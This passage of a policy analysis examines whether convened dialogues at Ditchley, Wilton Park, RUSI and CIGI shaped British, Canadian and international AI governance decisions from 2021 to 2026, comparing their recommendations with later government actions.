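Official status gave these events a direct route to the planners, but it does not prove that they changed the agenda. The government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, and one of them was to show how AI could be used for good globally. The British Academy's roundtable on AI for the public good took place on 12 October, more than five weeks later, so it cannot have put that objective on the list. The academy may have influenced how the sessions went or who was invited to speak.

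Ditchley's October dialogue fails the same test in the same way. A meeting meant to influence a summit's agenda should take place before the hosts publish the objectives, which for Bletchley meant in the summer.

### How long the turn to safety lasted

The evidence supports the claim that Ditchley gathered an unusually well-chosen group at a good moment. The meeting probably left some officials better informed, and it may have helped some of them judge people they would soon work with. There is no good evidence that Britain would have lacked the taskforce, the summit or the institute without the meeting, and the taskforce has another well-documented possible cause that came before it.

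Even if the conference did help to make safety a priority, the effect may not have lasted. In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, and Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, a post on an international law blog, Rachovitsa argues that the institute now deals only with security risks. She points out that it replaced references to "societal impacts" in its public material with "societal resilience" and removed references to unequal outcomes and public accountability.

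"Only" is probably too strong, since by her own account the institute went on to help lead international joint tests of AI models, and its research agenda still left some room for societal resilience and human influence. But the official emphasis on safety that began in June 2023 lasted only about twenty months. It ended with a new government in London, a new president in Washington and a change in priorities at the summits.

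The institution has lasted better than the word. In May 2026 it was still testing models and could still attract researchers who had turned down multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies. A budget, a staff and working relationships with the companies are harder to drop than a theme in a speech. A residential meeting seems more likely to have a lasting effect by helping to find the right person to build an institution than by persuading a minister to adopt a phrase.

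Even so, the institute never got the powers that some ideas in Ditchley's note would have required. Guests had discussed legally requiring companies to disclose safety information. More than three years later, The Star reported that the institute had no regulatory power and that its researchers did not receive information about how companies trained their top models.

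## Meetings held with or for governments, and what followed

The effects of Ditchley's February 2023 conference are hard to trace, partly because nobody in government had asked for it. No department was waiting for an answer, and no official had to record what the conference had contributed. When a government commissions or co-hosts a meeting, it usually has a decision to make, a deadline and staff who will write the resulting document, so outsiders can compare the meeting's recommendations with that document.

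### What a client adds

Canada's defence research agency, DRDC, co-organised a series of workshops on semi-autonomous systems, cyber security, and command and control. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Defence and Security*, the report on the series, the organisers wanted to inform the agency's own programmes and contribute to an AI strategy for the defence department and the armed forces. Because the strategy was identified in advance, anyone checking the workshops' influence knew to look there.

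When a meeting has no client, participants often end by looking for someone to act on its recommendations. In March 2026 Wilton Park held a dialogue on making different countries' cyber regulation more consistent. Haggman (2026), the rapporteur, wrote that the next phase should be implementation "through clear ownership", which suggests that nobody was yet responsible for carrying out the recommendations.

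Influence is also harder to measure when a meeting has a client. The officials who choose the meeting's question may later write the policy, so the meeting's conclusions and the policy can agree just because the same people shaped both. A commissioned meeting's ideas are therefore easier to find in official documents, but it is harder to show that they would have been missing without the meeting.

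### RUSI, Wilton Park and the National AI Strategy

RUSI and Wilton Park ran a series of workshops on Britain's future AI strategy for senior officials from across Whitehall. The intelligence agency GCHQ and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, supported the project. According to RUSI's *UK Government’s Future UK AI Strategy*, the workshops had three aims:

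- to let officials in different policy areas share what they had learned
- to work out how to merge existing guidance on AI into a single strategy for the whole public sector
- to find uses of AI that would make Britain more resilient and the Euro-Atlantic area more secure

RUSI thought the workshops were "likely to have played a part in the timing and formulation" of the National AI Strategy, which ministers announced in March 2021 and published that September. RUSI's description includes no dates or recommendations, but it mentions that the government had announced the plan and would publish it "this year", so RUSI must have written it between those two months.

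Several actions in the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) resemble the workshops' aims. Ministers promised an all-of-government approach to international work on AI within three months, and updated guidance on AI ethics and safety for the public sector. They also planned to work with national security and defence experts on reducing catastrophic risks. But most of the strategy covers skills, data, computing power, investment and regulation. One of its long-term actions, set for at least a year later, was to "join up across government" on where AI could help most. The workshops had also been meant to join up government, and that work was evidently unfinished.

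Ministers credited the AI Council for the strategy, writing that it had played a "central role" in gathering evidence. In January 2021 the council had published a roadmap with 16 recommendations, the main one being that Britain should have a national AI strategy. Ministers also acknowledged a survey that the council ran with the Alan Turing Institute, but they did not mention the workshops in this account.

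The AI Council (2021) minutes for 11 March support the ministers' version. Oliver Dowden, then the secretary of state for digital policy, attended and highlighted the commitment to a strategy that the government had announced earlier that day. He expected the council to play a leading role in developing it. The AI Council (2021) minutes for May show that officials were planning events on the strategy with the council and with business groups including the CBI and techUK.

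The March minutes do not rule out that the workshops influenced the strategy. On the day of the announcement, an official from the Office for AI presented the strategy's "emerging vision and priorities", so work on it had begun earlier. Officials who attended the workshops may have brought ideas to that work. One of the sponsors could also have influenced the strategy through the AI Council, because Dame Patricia Hodgson of the CDEI sat on it.

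RUSI's claim about timing is weak because the council had publicly called for a strategy two months before ministers promised one. RUSI's claim about formulation is more plausible but impossible to check without the recommendations. A GCHQ-supported series for officials would leave little public evidence even if it had been useful.

### Childhood and AI, April 2026

Wilton Park's dialogue on childhood and AI is a much better test, because the proposals are public and the government had to make decisions on the same subject within months. Wilton Park held the meeting in partnership with DSIT and the NSPCC, with support from Common Sense Media. It ran from 20 to 22 April 2026, during a national consultation on children's lives online that closed on 26 May.

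Dunn (2026), the rapporteur, listed three things participants wanted created: a set of national principles for AI and children, a nationwide youth forum, and a youth AI safety institute. The full Wilton Park report contains several dozen other suggestions. The table compares some of them with decisions in the government's July response to the consultation, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), and with a ministerial statement in *Online Safety* (2026), from Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

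| Suggestion in April 2026 | What the government announced afterwards | Known earlier origin |
|---|---|---|
| National principles for AI and children | Specific legal limits on services; no set of principles in the July response's opening summary | None known |
| A nationwide youth forum | A promise to involve children and young people as the new rules develop | The consultation already had a survey for ages 10 to 21 |
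| A youth AI safety institute | No institute in the opening summary | None known |
| Binding and urgent regulation of AI | A ban on sexualised chatbots for under-18s, and limits on sexual role play in other chatbots | New legal powers announced in February 2026 |
| Safety measures on devices as well as platforms | A promise in September of a law on device-level protection | An aim published in December 2025 |
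| Clear advice for parents | New guidance on screen use and a larger online safety hub | None known |
| Long-term studies of AI companions and of AI's effects on the brain | Independent studies of teenagers' mental health, but about the social media ban | None known |

The closest matches also have the clearest earlier origins. On 16 February the prime minister announced that he would take powers to act on the consultation without waiting for a new act of Parliament, according to the UK government's consultation web page, *Growing up in the online world* (2026). The government had therefore prepared to regulate two months before the Wilton Park meeting. The promise on devices is older. In September Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, traced it to an action plan on violence against women and girls that the government had published the previous December.

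Adopting the three new bodies and texts that participants proposed would be better evidence of influence, because few other people were asking for them by name. The same applies to some of the odder suggestions, such as "Youth TechNet", a network linking youth advocates with government and companies, or a social media plug-in that would report harmful content to the government. None of these proposals appears in the July summary of measures or in Nandy's statement, but the report is only a few months old and the government could still adopt them.

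Ministers also had other advice. More than 116,000 people answered the consultation, and nine in ten parents backed a ban on social media for under-16s. A separate expert panel first met on 5 May. According to the UK government's *Expert Panel for Growing up in the Online World* (2026), which summarises its meetings, the panel had to consider how well restrictions by age, by feature and by time would work. The policy that followed has all three: an age limit of 16, limits on livestreaming and contact with strangers, and a default curfew from midnight to 6 am for 16- and 17-year-olds. The panel's questions resemble the final policy much more than the Wilton Park proposals do, but those questions may also reflect what officials already had in mind.

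Ministers announced the main measures on 15 June, before Wilton Park published its report in July. Any effect on the June decisions must therefore have come through people who were at the meeting, most directly the government's own representatives. A commissioned meeting is supposed to offer this direct route, but it is easily lost. By September a different minister, Nandy, was announcing the next steps, and anything officials had learned at Wilton Park would help her only if they had passed it on.

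Young people designed and led the opening session, and many participants thought it one of the best examples of youth involvement they had seen. But the young people complained that organisers keep inviting the same individuals, which puts pressure on them and narrows the range of views. There is some evidence that young people more widely had different priorities. *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer* (Illingworth, 2026) examines seven events that the government held for young people as part of the consultation. Young people at those events most often asked for companies to label AI-generated content. The Wilton Park suggestions do not include this request, and the closest to it is a quality mark for child-friendly AI.

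Illingworth also searched the government's response and found no mention of labelling, watermarks or provenance. An official consultation with thousands of young respondents therefore had no visible effect on this point either, and it would be unfair to judge the three-day meeting in Sussex by a stricter standard.

### Canada's scenarios and its AI strategy

The Privy Council Office and CIGI held their Ottawa workshop on AI and national security on 26 March 2025. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy on 4 June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The workshop's ideas could have reached the strategy in the fourteen months between the two events.

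The Ottawa recommendations were far bolder than any in the British cases. As well as urging governments to prepare for superintelligence within five years, participants proposed arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers. They also wanted to stop anyone from building artificial general intelligence until a legitimate process had judged the global risk tolerable, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota. The table compares some of the recommendations with two chapters of the government's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* where such measures would most naturally appear, those on protecting Canadians and on international alliances.

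| Recommendation from the workshop | The strategy's chapters on protection and alliances |
|---|---|
| Prepare now for human-level or superhuman AI within five years | Nothing specific; a general promise to deal with threats from "advanced AI systems" |
| Prevent such AI until a legitimate process accepts the risk | Nothing |
| Arms-control agreements between AI powers | Nothing |
| Incident reporting, with protection for whistleblowers | Monitoring and reporting of incidents, but nothing on whistleblowers |
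| Closer work between security services and companies | Work with frontier AI companies on cyber and national security threats |
| Shared methods with allies for evaluating AI | Shared evaluation standards through a new alliance, and C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute |

The lower half of the table comes mostly from the mildest scenario, a stall in AI progress. That group also wanted the government to assess the effects on jobs, and Canada promises elsewhere in the strategy to track them. The recommendations that depend on superintelligence have no counterpart in these chapters. If the workshop influenced the strategy, it did so only where its advice was fairly conventional. Such advice could also have come from the more than 11,000 submissions Canada received or from its 28-member task force of experts.

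This is not necessarily a refusal. The workshop was for security and intelligence officials, whereas the strategy is a public plan that mostly concerns adoption, skills and industry. Advice on how to respond if a rival country builds a superintelligence would be more likely to appear in a classified paper than in the public strategy.

The workshop may also have had an influence through Policy Horizons Canada, the government's own foresight unit. Its staff led two of the groups in Ottawa, and in February 2026 it published four scenarios for AI in *Foresight on AI*. The unit had worked on AI before, so it would probably have written something similar without the workshop, but its staff may have learned from watching officials struggle with the Ottawa scenarios.

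The workshop has had a clearer effect on public debate. *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, a policy commentary from the Network for Strategic Analysis, cites it as an exercise co-hosted by the Privy Council Office that "concluded governments must prepare now" for human-level or superhuman systems. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote the workshop report in their own names and warned that it did not necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations. But the Privy Council Office's role as co-host lends the findings some official authority, whether or not the government accepts them.

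### Ditchley's meetings on digital sovereignty

Ditchley's series on digital sovereignty for middle powers had no government client. The first meeting, from 18 to 21 March 2026, was meant to launch a new programme. The Ditchley Foundation asked what practical steps democratic states could take to protect their data, keep essential services running and make AI models conform to local laws and norms. It had already ruled out full self-sufficiency in frontier AI as unrealistic for such countries.

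A second meeting followed from 8 to 10 June. According to Ditchley's *Digital sovereignty for middle powers II* (2026), participants in March had examined competing ideas of digital sovereignty and reframed them as the practical problem of "retaining agency" as competition between the great powers grows. The June meeting was to look for weak points in each layer of technology, test what arrangements with the large American cloud companies could deliver, and consider where middle powers had bargaining power.

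The best-documented result of the first meeting is the agenda of the second. This fits Ditchley's view that its guests should refine their thinking and take it home. But it gives outsiders nothing to compare with a government's decisions, because the foundation was not advising a particular government on a specific choice.

Canada's strategy has a whole chapter on working with allies to reduce dependence on the dominant technology companies, which is close to Ditchley's subject, but Ditchley's meetings did not start that policy. Canada and Germany launched their Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, a month before Ditchley's first meeting, and Carney published the strategy four days before the second. At least two governments had therefore begun to carry out the policy before Ditchley's guests discussed it, though the guests may have improved it or persuaded other countries to join.

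As a foundation, Ditchley could openly discuss the reach of American law and the volatility of American politics as risks to America's allies. A British or Canadian ministry that commissioned a meeting on that question would risk a diplomatic row if the invitation leaked. Independent meetings may therefore matter most for questions that governments don't want to be seen asking, though officials are also least likely to admit that a meeting influenced them on those questions.

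### Summit agendas after Bletchley

The United Nations General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Six months of consultations before the first session in July 2026 produced more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner and colleagues. The session had four themes: the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight.

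Tanner and colleagues mention no conference house in their account of these preparations, but they were summarising a summer of summits in a few pages, so the omission is only weak evidence that the houses had little influence. The scale of the process is stronger evidence, since a house that sent in its report on a meeting would have been one of 1,500 contributors. The four themes are also so broad that almost any meeting on AI would appear to have anticipated one of them.

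The link is more visible in the people involved. Yoshua Bengio, who helped convene the scientists' dialogue at Ditchley in October 2023, co-chairs the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, whose next annual report will inform the second session of the UN's dialogue on AI governance. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a guest at Ditchley in February 2023, sits on a new UN-backed commission that brings company executives together with heads of state. Both men are prominent enough that the UN would have had reason to want them even if they had never attended a Ditchley meeting.

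Even official preparation does not guarantee that a topic will appear in the G7 leaders' texts. In May, governments updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers, alongside a meeting of technology ministers. The leaders' texts from the June summit did not mention the process. A private meeting therefore has little chance of getting a topic onto the leaders' agenda without a government to sponsor it.

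The G7 leaders called for a safer digital space for minors, with safety by design and AI systems suited to the user's age. Three weeks later the UN secretary-general proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. In April, before either announcement, participants at Wilton Park had suggested safety by design and international meetings on child-safe AI, but nothing beyond the order of events connects their meeting to what followed. Many governments were already considering similar measures, and France, which hosted the G7, was not a partner in the Wilton Park meeting.

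It is unclear whether meetings at Wilton Park, Bellagio or Salzburg helped to prepare the Paris or New Delhi summits, or the intergovernmental conferences on military AI, and we cannot tell from the dates alone. For instance, Wilton Park held its meeting on AI in Africa about two months before the Paris summit, so it could have influenced speeches and side events but probably came too late to change the main themes.

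Officials and experts also meet off the record after summits to work out what happened. On 23 July 2026 the Forum for Cooperation on AI held a dialogue under the Chatham House Rule on the summer's events. Some participants thought the UN session had given governments from poorer countries their first real chance to shape global AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract. Participants also noted that the UN has so far authorised only one more session. A discussion like this, held ten months in advance, could help diplomats plan that session in New York in May 2027.

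### Do commissioned meetings only ratify?

A sceptic could take the British cases as evidence that governments commission meetings to endorse what they have already decided. On childhood and AI, the government acted on the suggestions for which it already had powers or a published aim. The proposals for new bodies, which would have cost money and created new critics, have made no visible progress. Participants in the workshops on the National AI Strategy discussed a single national strategy at about the time the government was preparing to announce one.

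The published reports suggest that the hosts wanted more than praise. The Wilton Park report has DSIT's name on the cover, yet it records young people's distrust of politics because "the government does not legislate for them", and it warns Britain not to "sleepwalk" into the AI revolution. The Ottawa report calls for limits on AI development that no government has adopted. An official who wanted a meeting to endorse a plan for rapid adoption would probably not have chosen three scenarios about superintelligence.

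This answers only the crudest form of the charge. Unadopted recommendations show that the guests were independent, but not that they had any influence. A department can let people say what they like, act on the parts that suit it and ignore the rest. The meeting would then have changed nothing, and the two tables would show the same pattern.

Better evidence of a meeting's influence would be officials changing their position afterwards and saying why. The closest example in these four cases is the British government's change of approach to children's devices. Some participants at Wilton Park had argued in April that voluntary commitments were not enough. In June the government nevertheless gave industry three months to produce plans for stopping children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images. In September, Nandy told Parliament that Apple and Google's commitments were significant but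 did "not meet the scale of this crisis", and she promised a law.

The government thus ended up closer to what those participants wanted. But Nandy gave the companies' performance over the summer as the reason, and said the government would reconsider whether it needs a law if the companies put effective protections in place while the law is being prepared. The change shows that policy was still open after the April meeting, but not that the meeting influenced it.

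Ratification can also be useful. The officials at the RUSI workshops came from departments with different AI guidance and probably different interests. If they left willing to support one strategy, the workshops would have made that strategy easier to carry out, even without adding any ideas to it. A minister who has already decided to regulate chatbots can still learn from the companies and the NSPCC which version of the rule would fail. Comparing texts would not reveal either benefit.

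Governments could make these benefits visible quite easily. Before co-hosting a meeting, a department could publish a page on its current plans and open questions. Six months later it could publish a reply to each recommendation, with a reason for any it rejected. British ministries already publish responses to consultations. DSIT's July response runs to dozens of pages, whereas a reply to the three next steps in Dunn's list would take less than a page.
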